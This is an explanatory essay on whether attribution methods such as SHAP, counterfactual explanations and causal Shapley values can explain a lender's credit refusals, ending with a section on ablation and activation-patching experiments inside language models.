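The conditional scores are the same for all four rules because they use only the decisions on actual applicants, so B can't tell from them which fact the lender relied on. The interventional scores can distinguish a lender that uses only M from one that uses only P, but only because they include unrealistic files. The objection to unrealistic files isn't decisive here, because B's question is also about a file that nobody submitted, one with the same postcode and no missed payment. The objection is stronger for a model with many inputs, because the score then averages over many unrealistic files, most of them not much like B's.

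But even the interventional scores can't distinguish "both M and P" from "M or P". Under one rule, either change alone would have got B the loan, and under the other, neither would.

### Compared with what?

Kumar and colleagues link this to Miller's point about foils. A SHAP score explains why the model gave this output rather than the average output. The average across all 1,000 applicants is 0.6, which is not a decision anyone receives. B wants to know why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it.

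One remedy is to replace the average with a particular person or group. Suppose the lender compares B with C, the approved applicant who has no missed payment and low credit use. B's missed payment then scores 1 and everything else scores 0. This is a good answer. If the lender compares A with C, the missed payment and high credit use score 1/2 each, which also looks reasonable.

However, A would get the same scores from the more lenient lender that refuses only people with both problems, even though A would need only one change there and needs two at the original lender. Kumar and colleagues explain that the effect of changing a single entry in someone's actual file is only one of the differences averaged into a Shapley value, so the value doesn't show that effect separately.

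The sign of a score can mislead too. In their example, a model's output is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so x has a score of +2. This person might think a higher x would raise the output further, but 2 is the highest output possible.

### When scores are no better than guessing

These could be unlucky examples. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general for methods with two properties:

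- A **complete** method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some reference data.
- A **linear** method treats a feature on its own if the model does. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which moves in small steps from a reference input to the real one and adds up each feature's effect along the way.

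Two models with income as their only input show why completeness is a problem. Suppose five incomes, from €10,000 to €50,000, are equally common, and an applicant earns €30,000. One model gives people at these incomes, from lowest to highest, approval chances of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. The other gives them 10, 70, 50, 30 and 90 percent. Both models give this applicant a 50 percent chance, which is also the average in each model, so any complete method must give income a score of zero in both. Yet earning €10,000 more would raise the applicant's chance to 70 percent in the first model and lower it to 30 percent in the second.

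In the theorem, a user sees only the scores and has to decide between two descriptions of what happens when one feature changes slightly. For example, the output might rise or it might fall. Specificity is the user's chance of being right when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the chance of being right when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the description. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any complete and linear method,

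specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the scores and flipped a coin would get 1/2 for both, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and that some of the reference data lies outside the small range the user cares about. The second is that the user can't rule out models that behave in the given way within that range and consist of a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough for this. Under these assumptions, one can keep a model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and change its behaviour far away to give the score any value.

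The theorem doesn't cover a model with three yes/no inputs, or one that the user knows to be linear. It also concerns the worst case, so a score may be a good guide to many actual models. But Bilodeau and colleagues find a similar result on average for a very simple family of models, xⁿ times a random number, minus x. At x = 1, with suitable reference data, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

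They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. For 20 examples from each dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They then checked how well the scores predicted whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

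SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Some simpler methods, including the gradient (the slope of the output at the applicant's own values), did much better on some of the tables. These simpler methods failed in other cases, and on images no method did much better than guessing. All the models were neural networks, so the experiments are weaker evidence about the tree-based models that many people use SHAP to explain.

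The mistake also matters outside lending. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded that rules with Shapley values close to zero "had no effect" on the measured survival benefit, but even a value of zero doesn't establish that a rule had no effect.

Running the model on altered inputs does work. Suppose a user wants to know whether a 5 percent change in any of ten features could move a model's output by more than 1 percent, and knows that the output can't change faster than the inputs. About 20,000 runs would detect such a change more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. That takes a long time if the model is slow, but checking whether B's missed payment made a difference takes only one run.

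### Why good advice sometimes has to jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, want the scores, taken together, to point towards a change that would give the person the outcome they want, if such a change is within reach. This is a weaker requirement than accurately predicting the output. They call a method "recourse sensitive" if it always meets this requirement. They also want the method to be robust, meaning that a tiny change in someone's file never makes the scores jump.

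They prove that for any reasonable measure of what people want, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can do both. The proof assumes only that some people are dissatisfied with their output but can imagine a better one, and that the range of possible inputs is wider than the distance a person can move.

To see how the proof works, suppose the output is x², and people want to raise it by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. Someone at x = 1 has to move right, and someone at x = −1 has to move left. Between −0.75 and 0.75, either direction works. A recourse-sensitive score must therefore be negative at −1 and positive at 1. If it changes smoothly, it must be zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75, where it indicates no direction even though both would work.

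Van Erven's attempts to get a new Dutch railway card inspired their other example. An automated check accepts a photo only if the person contrasts enough with the background. For one rejected photo, the gradient and one of two versions of LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the input, identified changes that would help. For another, every method they tried gave all the pixels the same score. Those scores were no help, because changing every pixel equally makes the whole photo lighter or darker without changing the contrast. Two photos aren't enough to tell how often this happens, but the conflict arises for any model where some people need to change their inputs in one direction and people with similar inputs need to change theirs in the opposite direction.

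Counterfactual explanations can also change sharply between similar people. They always give recourse when it is available, and for some models this makes sharp changes unavoidable. Suppose a lender plots applicants by two features, refuses everyone inside a circle and approves everyone outside it. Two applicants just either side of the centre would be told to move in opposite directions, although their files are almost identical, and both would be getting correct advice. So an explanation that changes sharply between similar people doesn't necessarily misdescribe the model.

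Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should come before robustness when the two conflict. They suggest giving people a set of options rather than one, or describing the decision with more abstract features for which the model is linear. Recourse and robustness also don't conflict if the accepted region is convex, meaning every point between two accepted points is also accepted. The nearest accepted point then moves smoothly as the applicant's file changes.

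### Retraining the model

Scores can also change when a lender retrains its model on the same data. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that, when features are strongly correlated, no ranking for a single trained model can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. In their example, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 retrainings with different random starting points, SHAP could rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. The reasons a lender in the United States gives for refusing credit might then change too. Caraker and colleagues found such instability in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

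They propose averaging the scores of 25 or more models and reporting ties. This is useful for learning which features matter to models of that type. But B's lender used one model, which the average might not describe. Even if retraining changes the ranking, each ranking may be accurate for its own model. B could complain separately about the lender's arbitrary choice between models.

### Three causal misreadings

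In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as what to compare an input with and how to treat missing features. They list three causal readings of scores that they say have appeared in published research. The standard methods support none of these readings without strong extra assumptions. The loan example shows what can go wrong with each. Compared with all 1,000 applicants, B's interventional scores are 0.45 for M, −0.05 for U and 0 for P. A's are 0.2 for M, 0.2 for U and 0 for P.

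- **The feature caused the prediction.** B's low credit use has a score that isn't zero, but it did not cause the refusal.
- **Changing the feature by one unit would change the output by its score.** Removing the missed payment changes B's output by 1, not 0.45. It changes A's output by 0, not 0.2.
- **A feature with a higher score matters more in the world.** The scores would be the same whether or not missed payments had anything to do with failing to repay a loan.

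Sarpong and Commey's claim that attribution methods compute associations is too broad, because the interventional version averages the effects of interventions on the model's inputs. Those scores are still a poor fit for A and B because they average over many files, and each applicant is asking about only one.

The survey ends with a ten-item checklist for anyone who reports attribution scores. It includes the exact output being explained, what counts as a feature, the reference data, the treatment of missing features, the random seeds, and the known ways the method can fail. For tables of data, Sarpong and Commey recommend the interventional version as the default. The checklist would let an auditor reproduce the lender's scores and see what they mean. But a lender could complete all ten items without telling A that one change isn't enough.

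Caraker and colleagues say that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem makes disagreement between attribution methods unavoidable, but the theorem is about how little the scores of complete and linear methods reveal about a model, not about whether methods agree. They also say it proves that a method can't be both complete and linear, which is wrong because SHAP is both.

### Breakfast and diabetes

People also use attribution to learn about the world, for example to find out what is connected with a disease. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how this can go wrong even with two features and perfect knowledge of the probabilities. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their invented figures, 15 percent of patients have diabetes, and

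glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates eaten + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + random noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10. For a patient with a reading of 133, the chance of diabetes is about 99 percent if they ate 30 units of carbohydrates, but below 1 percent if they ate 90, because the larger breakfast accounts for the high reading. The conventional Shapley values, which use conditional averages, therefore make a large breakfast look as if it protects against diabetes.

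Breakfast is a suppressor variable here. It doesn't predict diabetes by itself, but it improves the prediction by accounting for some of the variation in glucose. Breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, so a misleading association appears between them when the calculation holds the observed glucose reading fixed.

Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley (causal context Shapley), sets the other features by intervention instead of observing them. With Y for the disease, the contribution of feature X when the features in S are the context becomes

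E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

If someone set the glucose level by hand, it would no longer be evidence about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. In a second invented example, the conventional scores made a high body mass index look protective, and cc-Shapley reversed this. On real data about proteins in cells, cc-Shapley also removed some apparent negative associations.

To use the method, a researcher needs to know the causal graph, which shows what affects what in the world. The researcher must also fit two models for every feature in every context, which is impractical when there are many features. Several other versions of the Shapley value also use such a graph.

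More importantly for accountability, cc-Shapley scores a feature's relevance to the disease, not to a model's output. A hospital's model might properly lower its estimate of disease risk for patients who ate a large breakfast. If a patient asked why the model had rated them as low risk, the breakfast would be part of the true answer, but a score of zero would leave it out.

### What the scores are good for

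If a model adds up points for independent features, a feature's score is its weight times its distance from the average. The score therefore measures the effect of an intervention, since it equals the amount the output would change if the feature moved to its average value. The method in the American commentary on credit refusals, which compares an applicant's points with an average, works in much the same way.

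For other models, a nonzero interventional score still shows that the model uses the feature, as long as the calculation is exact. An auditor who found such a score for race would have good evidence that race affects the model's output for some files, and could then check whether it does for a particular applicant's file. A score of zero wouldn't clear the lender, because positive and negative effects can cancel out. Conditional scores can help the auditor find proxies, provided nobody presents them as a list of the features the model used.

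Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose that whoever provides an explanation should also have to say what people can conclude from it. One of their sample cards is for a loan applicant refused by a small decision tree. According to the card, saving 100 Deutschmarks would reverse the decision as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job might alter the result. For SHAP, they would add information about how stable the scores are and whether they track the model's predictions. They argue that SHAP scores are uninformative about complex models without this information, and that even this information can't help if the features interact strongly.

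The scores can also help a lender whose model has 50 inputs decide what to test. If the lender picks the five features with the highest interventional scores, it has only 31 combinations of changes to test and can run the model on all of them. For A, this would show that the missed payment and the high credit use would both have to change before the decision did. The lender could still miss a cause whose score was close to zero.

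## Must an explanation reach causes in the world outside the model?

Running a lender's model on altered versions of an applicant's file can show which entries caused a refusal, but not how those entries came about. Under the weak version of the thesis, an explanation of the decision can stop at the entries, while under the strong version it must also include their causes in the applicant's life.

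### Stopping at the software

Fernández-Loría and colleagues define the weak version precisely. They treat an explanation as a set of inputs where changing all of them changes the decision, but changing only some of them doesn't. For B, the set contains just the missed payment, and for A, it contains the missed payment and the high credit use. Anyone who can run the system can check both explanations without knowing why people miss payments.

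The system that makes a decision can include more than the model. A bank's model might estimate that an applicant is quite likely to default, and the bank might lend anyway because the interest rate is high enough. Explaining only the estimate would leave out the interest rate and the bank's cut-off, which also affect the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues want the explanation to cover the whole procedure. This is still the weak version, because the pricing rule is part of the bank's own system.

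Wachter and colleagues compare such explanations to statements about what a person believes. Suppose someone believes it is raining because they hear water on the roof, and would stop believing it if the noise stopped. The noise explains their belief even if the water comes from a hose. Likewise, the missed payment explains B's refusal whether or not missed payments are related to default.

Many researchers in explainable AI probably mean this kind of explanation. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that "explanation" in the field generally means understanding how a model works, not how the world works. They criticize the field severely, but they would keep the technical analysis of models as long as nobody presents it as an account of real-world phenomena. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) find in *From What Ifs to Insights* that causal inference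 and explainable AI share the core idea of a counterfactual but use and interpret it differently. This difference may account for some of the dispute between the two versions.

The weak version can still require a lot. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, argues that a counterfactual explanation always gives some information about what caused a model's output, but that nobody can guarantee that this information is complete. In Baron's example, a bank refuses a loan to Alex, who suspects that race was one of the causes. The bank reports the smallest changes to Alex's file that would have led its model to approve the loan. If the bank always counts a change of race as bigger than a change in income or savings, race will never appear in the report.

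Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, worry that this could happen even if no one is dishonest. Developers often design counterfactual explanations to pick out whatever is easiest for a person to change. An applicant could conclude that the refusal was due to things under their control when it largely depended on their race.

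Alex needs a complete list of causes to decide whether a challenge is worthwhile, but they are all inside the model. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) argues that examples of files with a better result explain little unless the causal equation that supports them is also given. For A, the equation says that either a missed payment or high credit use is enough for a refusal. The lender can state this rule without investigating anyone's life.

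### Advice that has to work

Recourse is harder to provide with an explanation that covers only the software. Suppose the lender finds that A's missed payment was a clerk's mistake and deletes it, so A only needs to lower their credit use. A owes $3,000, or 60 percent of the combined $5,000 limit on two cards, and the lender counts anything above 50 percent as high. A pays off $1,000 and, hoping to look like a safer borrower, closes the card with a $2,000 limit. A now owes $2,000 against a limit of $3,000, or 67 percent, and the lender refuses again. If A had kept the card open, the figure would have been 40 percent and the lender would have approved the loan.

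The lender told A the truth, because its model would have approved a file with low credit use, but it did not explain how to get such a file. Barocas and colleagues say that such explanations rely on a hidden assumption that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world. They think this assumption is often reasonable, and give the example that someone who needs to reduce their total lines of credit can cancel a card. A's mistake shows that even this action can backfire when a model uses the share of the credit limit in use.

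In another of their examples, a lender considers income and length of employment. An applicant told only that their income is too low might take a better-paid job and be refused again because the move resets their length of employment. If they wait for a raise instead, both figures improve, and a smaller raise than the lender mentioned might be enough.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, turn this into a different optimisation problem. An ordinary counterfactual search looks for the closest file that the model would approve. They look for the cheapest set of actions that would lead to such a file:

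minimise cost(a), subject to f(xₐ) = approve

Here a is a set of interventions on the applicant's circumstances, f is the lender's model, and xₐ is the file that would result. The computer finds xₐ by applying Pearl's three steps to a structural causal model of the applicant's circumstances. For A, the causal model needs little more than the amount owed, the limit, and the equation "U = 1 if the amount owed is more than half the limit". Setting the amount owed to $2,000 leads to approval, but not if the limit is also set to $3,000.

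Karimi and colleagues prove that copying the changes from a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to work only if the features a person changes don't affect any others. Such effects can help, as they do for the earlier applicant, who needs a smaller raise to get the loan because savings rise with income. An ordinary search would instead produce a recommendation to find another $5,000 in savings, which by the researchers' measure takes about twice the effort of the raise. The effects can also do harm. A farming team that moves its rice paddy uphill on the basis of a model's output may gain nothing, since the air there is colder.

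They also distinguish features that a person can act on from features that change only as a result of something else. A person's credit score can rise, but the person can't set it directly. Similarly, A can change their credit use only through the amount owed and the limits.

They tested the method on public records of German bank loans. The model classified one 32-year-old man, who had $1,938 of credit over 24 months, as a risky customer. The advice from the ordinary search was, in effect, to wait six years. The advice from the new method was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. They counted this as 42 percent less effort. For 50 people with unfavourable results, the ordinary advice would take 39 percent more effort on average with one type of model and 65 percent more with another.

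These figures are less impressive than they sound. The method picks the available actions that take the least effort according to its own equations, so by that measure it can't do worse than the ordinary advice. The researchers fitted the equations to the records by linear regression, using a causal graph they had assumed. Nobody followed the advice, and a real borrower who did might find that the bank keeps the 24-month term.

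Wachter and colleagues have suggested that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. If an applicant made the stated changes, the lender would have to approve the loan even if it had since retrained its model. This would protect A against a new model, but not against closing the card, because A would not have made the stated change.

To give A good advice, a lender only has to explain how it calculates credit use, but other advice depends on facts about the person. Barocas and colleagues point out that the same change can be easy for one person and hard for another, and that a job with better health insurance may be worth taking even if it delays a loan. To account for this, a lender would have to learn about applicants' health, families and plans. They think that would be a disaster for privacy, and they call it a paradox that respecting people's autonomy in this way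 would mean intruding on it.

The other hidden assumptions have less to do with causes in the world. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year of employment, while a competitor's might make it $10,000, so the two could give the same person different advice. A model might favour people who have been in a job for two to four years over those who have stayed longer. A lender also has to decide which interest rate its advice should aim for, and might choose the most profitable one.

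### A postcode that works through payments

Another argument for the strong version is that something can influence a decision without appearing in the rule. Here are two possible reasons why missed payments are so much more common inside the postcode:

- The factory in the postcode closed, so living there caused the missed payments.
- People with insecure jobs tend to rent in the postcode because it's cheap, and they also tend to miss payments wherever they live. Insecure work is a common cause of both.

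Suppose all 1,000 people had lived somewhere else. If the first story is the whole explanation, the lender would have refused 360 of them instead of 600, because the refusal rate outside the postcode is 36 percent. If the second story is the whole explanation, the lender would still have refused 600. Changing the postcode in the files makes no difference in either case.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, developed a version of the Shapley value that takes such influences into account. The interventional version fills in an applicant's missing features as if no feature ever affected another. Heskes and colleagues ask how the missing features would respond if someone intervened on the known ones in the world:

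v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The difference for B appears in the earlier simplified case, where half of the applicants with low credit use have both the postcode and a missed payment, and half have neither.

| What someone sets for B | Average output if P causes M | Average output if a common cause produces both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| M = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| M = 1 and P = 1 | 1 | 1 |

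If P causes M, the scores are

- φ_P = ½ (1 − 1/2) + ½ (1 − 1) = 1/4
- φ_M = ½ (1 − 1/2) + ½ (1 − 1) = 1/4

and if a common cause produces both, they are

- φ_P = ½ (1/2 − 1/2) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0
- φ_M = ½ (1 − 1/2) + ½ (1 − 1/2) = 1/2

The model, the records and B's file are the same in both cases, so the scores differ only because the world outside the model differs. In both cases, the conditional version would give scores of 1/4 and 1/4, and the interventional version would give 0 and 1/2.

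Heskes and colleagues also split each score into a direct and an indirect part. When P causes M, the postcode's score of 1/4 is entirely indirect, because the model never reads the postcode. Without that label, B could easily think the score meant that the lender had looked at the address.

An asymmetric variant counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If P causes M, this variant gives the postcode the full 1/2 and the missed payment nothing. Heskes and colleagues think the better choice may depend on the context. They add that inserting a causal link of zero strength between two features can make the asymmetric scores jump.

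Heskes and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that predicts bike rentals in Washington, D.C. It predicted about 6,100 rentals for one October day and 6,200 for a December day, both at about 13 degrees. The interventional scores attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal scores also attributed part of each prediction to the season, so the explanations for the two days differed. This makes sense because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Heskes and colleagues argue that the causal scores are closer to how people explain things, but they didn't test this on users.

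The interventional score of zero is the right answer under either story if B asks whether the lender used the postcode, but it is wrong under the factory story if a regulator asks whether living in the postcode makes refusals more likely.

B might also ask, "Would I have got the loan if I had lived somewhere else?" Even if everyone accepts the factory story, the original records aren't enough to answer this. Of the 500 people inside the postcode, 400 missed a payment, but only 100 would have missed one if they had lived outside it. If those 100 are all among the 400, then 300 of the 400 would have paid on time elsewhere. If they are instead the 100 who actually paid, all 400 would have. So for someone like B, the chance of paying on time elsewhere is between 75 and 100 percent.

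### Proxies

Discrimination is probably the strongest case for looking at causes outside the model. Suppose most people in the postcode belong to a protected ethnic group and few people elsewhere do. A complaint of discrimination is then about the causal path from group membership to refusal, and there may be more than one.

A lender that refused everyone from the postcode would be using it as a proxy for ethnicity. An auditor could establish this without a causal model of society that explains why members of the group live there. The auditor could change the postcode in the files to show that it affects decisions, and use ordinary statistics to show that it correlates with ethnicity.

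The original lender doesn't use the postcode, but it still refuses more members of the group because more of them have missed payments. Whether they have a complaint against the lender may depend on why those payments were missed. The factory may have closed, or the lender may have charged people in the postcode higher interest for years, causing them to fall behind. In the second case, the lender's model is penalising people for a problem the lender helped to create. The model gives any given file the same output in both cases, so no test of the model could tell the two cases apart.

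A causal account might not settle the complaint, because two people could agree on every path from ethnicity to refusal and still disagree about which ones are unfair. One might say that a lender may rely on missed payments whatever caused them, and the other that it shouldn't pass on the effects of past discrimination. But they need to know what the paths are before they can have this argument.

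### Is the true causal model necessary?

The most ambitious defence of the strong version is in Karimi's 2026 paper, which claims to prove that explanation requires the true causal model. It starts with six questions:

1. What explains the distribution of the data?
2. What underlying factors generate the data?
3. How does the model turn inputs into outputs?
4. How do its internal mechanisms work?
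5. Why did it make a specific decision?
6. Why would the decision differ if the input had been different?

Karimi calls an answer "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model predicts. The first of two theorems is that the true model is sufficient to answer all six questions, assuming it has no causal loops and no unmeasured common causes. This is hard to dispute, because a structural causal model determines every association, intervention and counterfactual among its variables.

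The second theorem is that the true model is also necessary. Anyone who uses a model that differs from it in even one equation, or in the distribution of the background variables, will get at least one of the six questions wrong.

The proof assumes that for any two different models, at least one of the six questions has different answers. The rest follows almost immediately, because a wrong model must differ from the true one on at least one question, and the true model's answer is correct by definition. Karimi supports the assumption by noting that two models can imply the same associations even when an arrow in one points the opposite way in the other. Questions 1 and 2 have the same answers in both models, but questions about interventions or counterfactuals have different ones.

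Even if the assumption holds, we can't tell from the theorem which question the wrong model gets wrong. Suppose the lender believes the insecure-work story when the factory story is true. It will be wrong about what would happen if people lived elsewhere, but right that its software would have approved B's file without the missed payment. B needs a correct answer to only one of the six questions, the one about the software, and the lender can get it by running the program once.

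The answer also depends on which system the "true causal model" describes. Karimi says that questions about a model's internal workings call for a causal model of the software, and in a neural network the variables of that causal model are the layers and outputs. A lender already has its own software, so for questions 3 and 4 the theorems are compatible with the weak version, even though "the process that generated the data", which they refer to, sounds like the world.

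Karimi describes the result as a "normative ideal" and compares it to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor, which researchers try to approximate but rarely have. The paper allows correlations for spotting patterns and says that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what the person wants to do with it. This position is sensible, but much weaker than the claim that every explanation requires the true model.

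The paper also acknowledges that some questions are difficult to express in a structural causal model, such as "What if a reasonable person had acted differently?" A court might ask something very similar when deciding whether a lender was negligent.

### Learning causes from records

If an account has to include causes in the world, someone has to find them. Heskes and colleagues concede that a practitioner will hardly ever have a complete causal model. With their method, whoever calculates the scores has to supply only a rough order of which features come first and a judgment about whether features at the same stage affect each other or share a common cause.

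In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn the graph from data instead. They use the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. The algorithm links every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent once certain other variables are known. It then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can.

On the lender's records, this would remove the link between the postcode and the decision, because the postcode adds no information about the decision once the missed payment is known. It would keep the link between the postcode and missed payments but couldn't determine its direction, because the records fit both directions equally well. A second algorithm then estimates the effect under each possible graph. Living in the postcode would raise the chance of refusal by 48 percentage points under one graph and have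 no effect under the other. Ng and colleagues work with mean effects, and the mean here would be 24 points, which is wrong under both graphs.

The PC algorithm excludes the insecure-work story because it assumes that the data include every common cause. Other information can help. If someone missed a payment before moving to the postcode, living there can't have caused the missed payment. But real lenders use many more than three features, and Karimi notes that the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

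Estimates can be unstable even when researchers know which cause to study. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, estimated how much eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, adds to a household's financial assets. They used records of 9,915 households and reran the analysis five times with different random splits. For one typical household, the estimates averaged about $7,200, with a standard deviation of about $1,800. A lender that told A how a new job would affect A's savings could easily be wrong by a similar proportion.

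Georgiades and Varnava also show that using a prediction model for this purpose can be misleading. They reanalysed an experiment in Pennsylvania that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependent ranked only 13th among the features that predicted how long people stayed unemployed, but second among those that explained why the bonus affected some people more than others. To estimate those effects, they had to assume, among other things, that no unmeasured factor influenced both who got the offer and how long people stayed unemployed. Randomizing the offer can justify that assumption, but it usually can't be justified from a lender's records.

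### Who needs which version?

| Who is asking | What they want to know | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| B | Did a wrong entry cause the refusal? | Causes inside the system |
| Alex | Did the model use race against me? | All the causes inside the system |
| A | What should I do before I reapply? | Causes inside the system, and the effects of A's actions on the file |
| A regulator | Does living in the postcode lead to refusals? | Causes in the world |
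| An auditor | Does the lender refuse one group more often? | An association |

Even when someone needs to know about causes in the world, the lender doesn't necessarily have to explain them. A debt adviser may know more about A's options, and a regulator can commission a study that compares many lenders and areas. It seems reasonable to require every lender to explain the causes inside its own system, because it has the software and the files.

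The case for requiring an explanation to reach causes outside the model is strongest in two situations. A lender that advises A on how to qualify is making a claim about what A's actions will do, so it should check that the advice works. And if the lender's own interest rates may have caused the missed payments, it can't answer the complaint by pointing out that its model doesn't use the postcode.

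## Can the causes inside a large neural network be found?

A lender with a three-input rule can explain its decisions by testing eight files. Suppose it replaces the rule with a large language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and writes "approve" or "refuse". The input no longer has an entry for missed payments that someone could switch to "no". An auditor could still edit the statements and run the model again, but there would be thousands of possible edits. If missed payments matter, the model has to detect them in pages of transactions, and looking inside the model for the activity that detects them might help.

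Such a model is a neural network, made of simple units called neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the activations in earlier layers. The model is ideal for experiments in one respect, because engineers can read every activation, change any of them and run the network again, which nobody can do with a brain. Karimi calls the study of these inner workings, mechanistic interpretability, a prime example of exact causal discovery, but adds that tracking billions of small parts is too much for a person to comprehend. B couldn't use a list of a billion causes, so researchers have to describe the causes with a few variables that a person can follow, and show that the description is right.

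### Finding information and changing it

Researchers can look inside a network by probing, which means training a small model, the probe, to predict some fact from the network's activations. If a probe could predict whether an applicant lives in the postcode, this would show that the network carries that information, but the postcode might still be irrelevant to the decision, as it was to the original rule.

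To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and observe the output. In ablation, they remove a part's contribution, often by setting its activation to zero or to an average. In activation patching, they replace its activation with the one it had on a different input. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe patching as three runs:

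1. a clean run on the original input
2. a corrupt run on an input that lacks the relevant information
3. a run in which researchers swap one part's activation between the two and let the rest of the computation proceed

Putting the corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether the part was necessary for the answer, and putting the clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether the part is sufficient to restore that answer. Both are interventions in Pearl's sense on a variable inside the network.

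### Turning Scar into Simba

The AI company Goodfire demonstrated ablation with a riddle about *The Lion King*. A language model answered "Scar", but after researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons made little difference. To find out how much of such a group is necessary, Yavuz (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, patching 12 neurons in smaller models.

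The question needs two steps, one from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and one from Simba to Scar. The experiment goes like this:

1. Run the model on the two-step question. It answers "Scar". Record the margin, which is the model's score for "Scar" minus its score for "Simba".
2. Run it on the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" It answers "Simba". Record the activations at the end of the question.
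3. Estimate how much copying each neuron's activation from the second run into the first would reduce the margin. Test the 300 most promising neurons individually, then choose the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect.
4. Run the two-step question again, overwriting only those 12 activations at the end of the question.
5. Repeat step 4 with 12 random neurons from the same layers.

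Patching the chosen neurons makes the model answer "Simba". Yavuz tried this on two-step questions in three models. The answer began with the intermediate name or place for 9 of 11 questions in each of two models and 8 of 10 in the third. Patching random neurons never reversed the model's preference.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that made a model prefer "Simba" had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common each reversed it on their own.

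Two separate groups of neurons can each be a cause of "Scar" without contradiction, just as the missed payment and the high credit use are each a cause of A's refusal at the more lenient lender. It would be a mistake, though, to report either group as *the* cause.

Networks can also resemble the original lender, where removing one problem doesn't help A. Yavuz cites earlier studies in which researchers ablated the part of a network that normally did the job, and other parts took over. A part can therefore matter even if ablating it changes nothing.

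Ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a small model answered questions about capital cities, and the margin for the right answer fell by 27 percent. Setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the activations they had on *other* capital questions, the margin barely changed, because those activations were nearly the same for every question. The answer depended on these neurons, as the Challenger disaster depended on oxygen, but they don't explain why the answer was Paris and not Stockholm.

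In the *Lion King* experiment, patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin substantially, so part of the effect came from disrupting the answer "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba". *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists other assumptions behind patching experiments, including that the patched parts account for all the causal pathways and that patching doesn't activate a pathway that would otherwise have stayed dormant.

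### Do attribution scores find the same causes?

Intervening on every part of a large model takes a long time, so it would help if Shapley values, which divide an output among its inputs, could identify the important parts. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether they can, using sentences from film reviews and GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model.

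They first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the activity in one layer as a list of features, in this case 32,768, most of them inactive at any moment. They trained probes to predict from these features whether a review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probes' predictions. Then they raised the activity of 116 of the features, one at a time, and measured how far each change shifted the language model's prediction between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

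Features with higher scores tended to have larger effects, but only weakly, with correlations of 0.26 for a simple probe and 0.28 for a more complex one. The scores did not predict the direction of the effect. For the complex probe, the scores from SHAP and two other attribution methods still matched each other fairly well, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that their scores identify causes.

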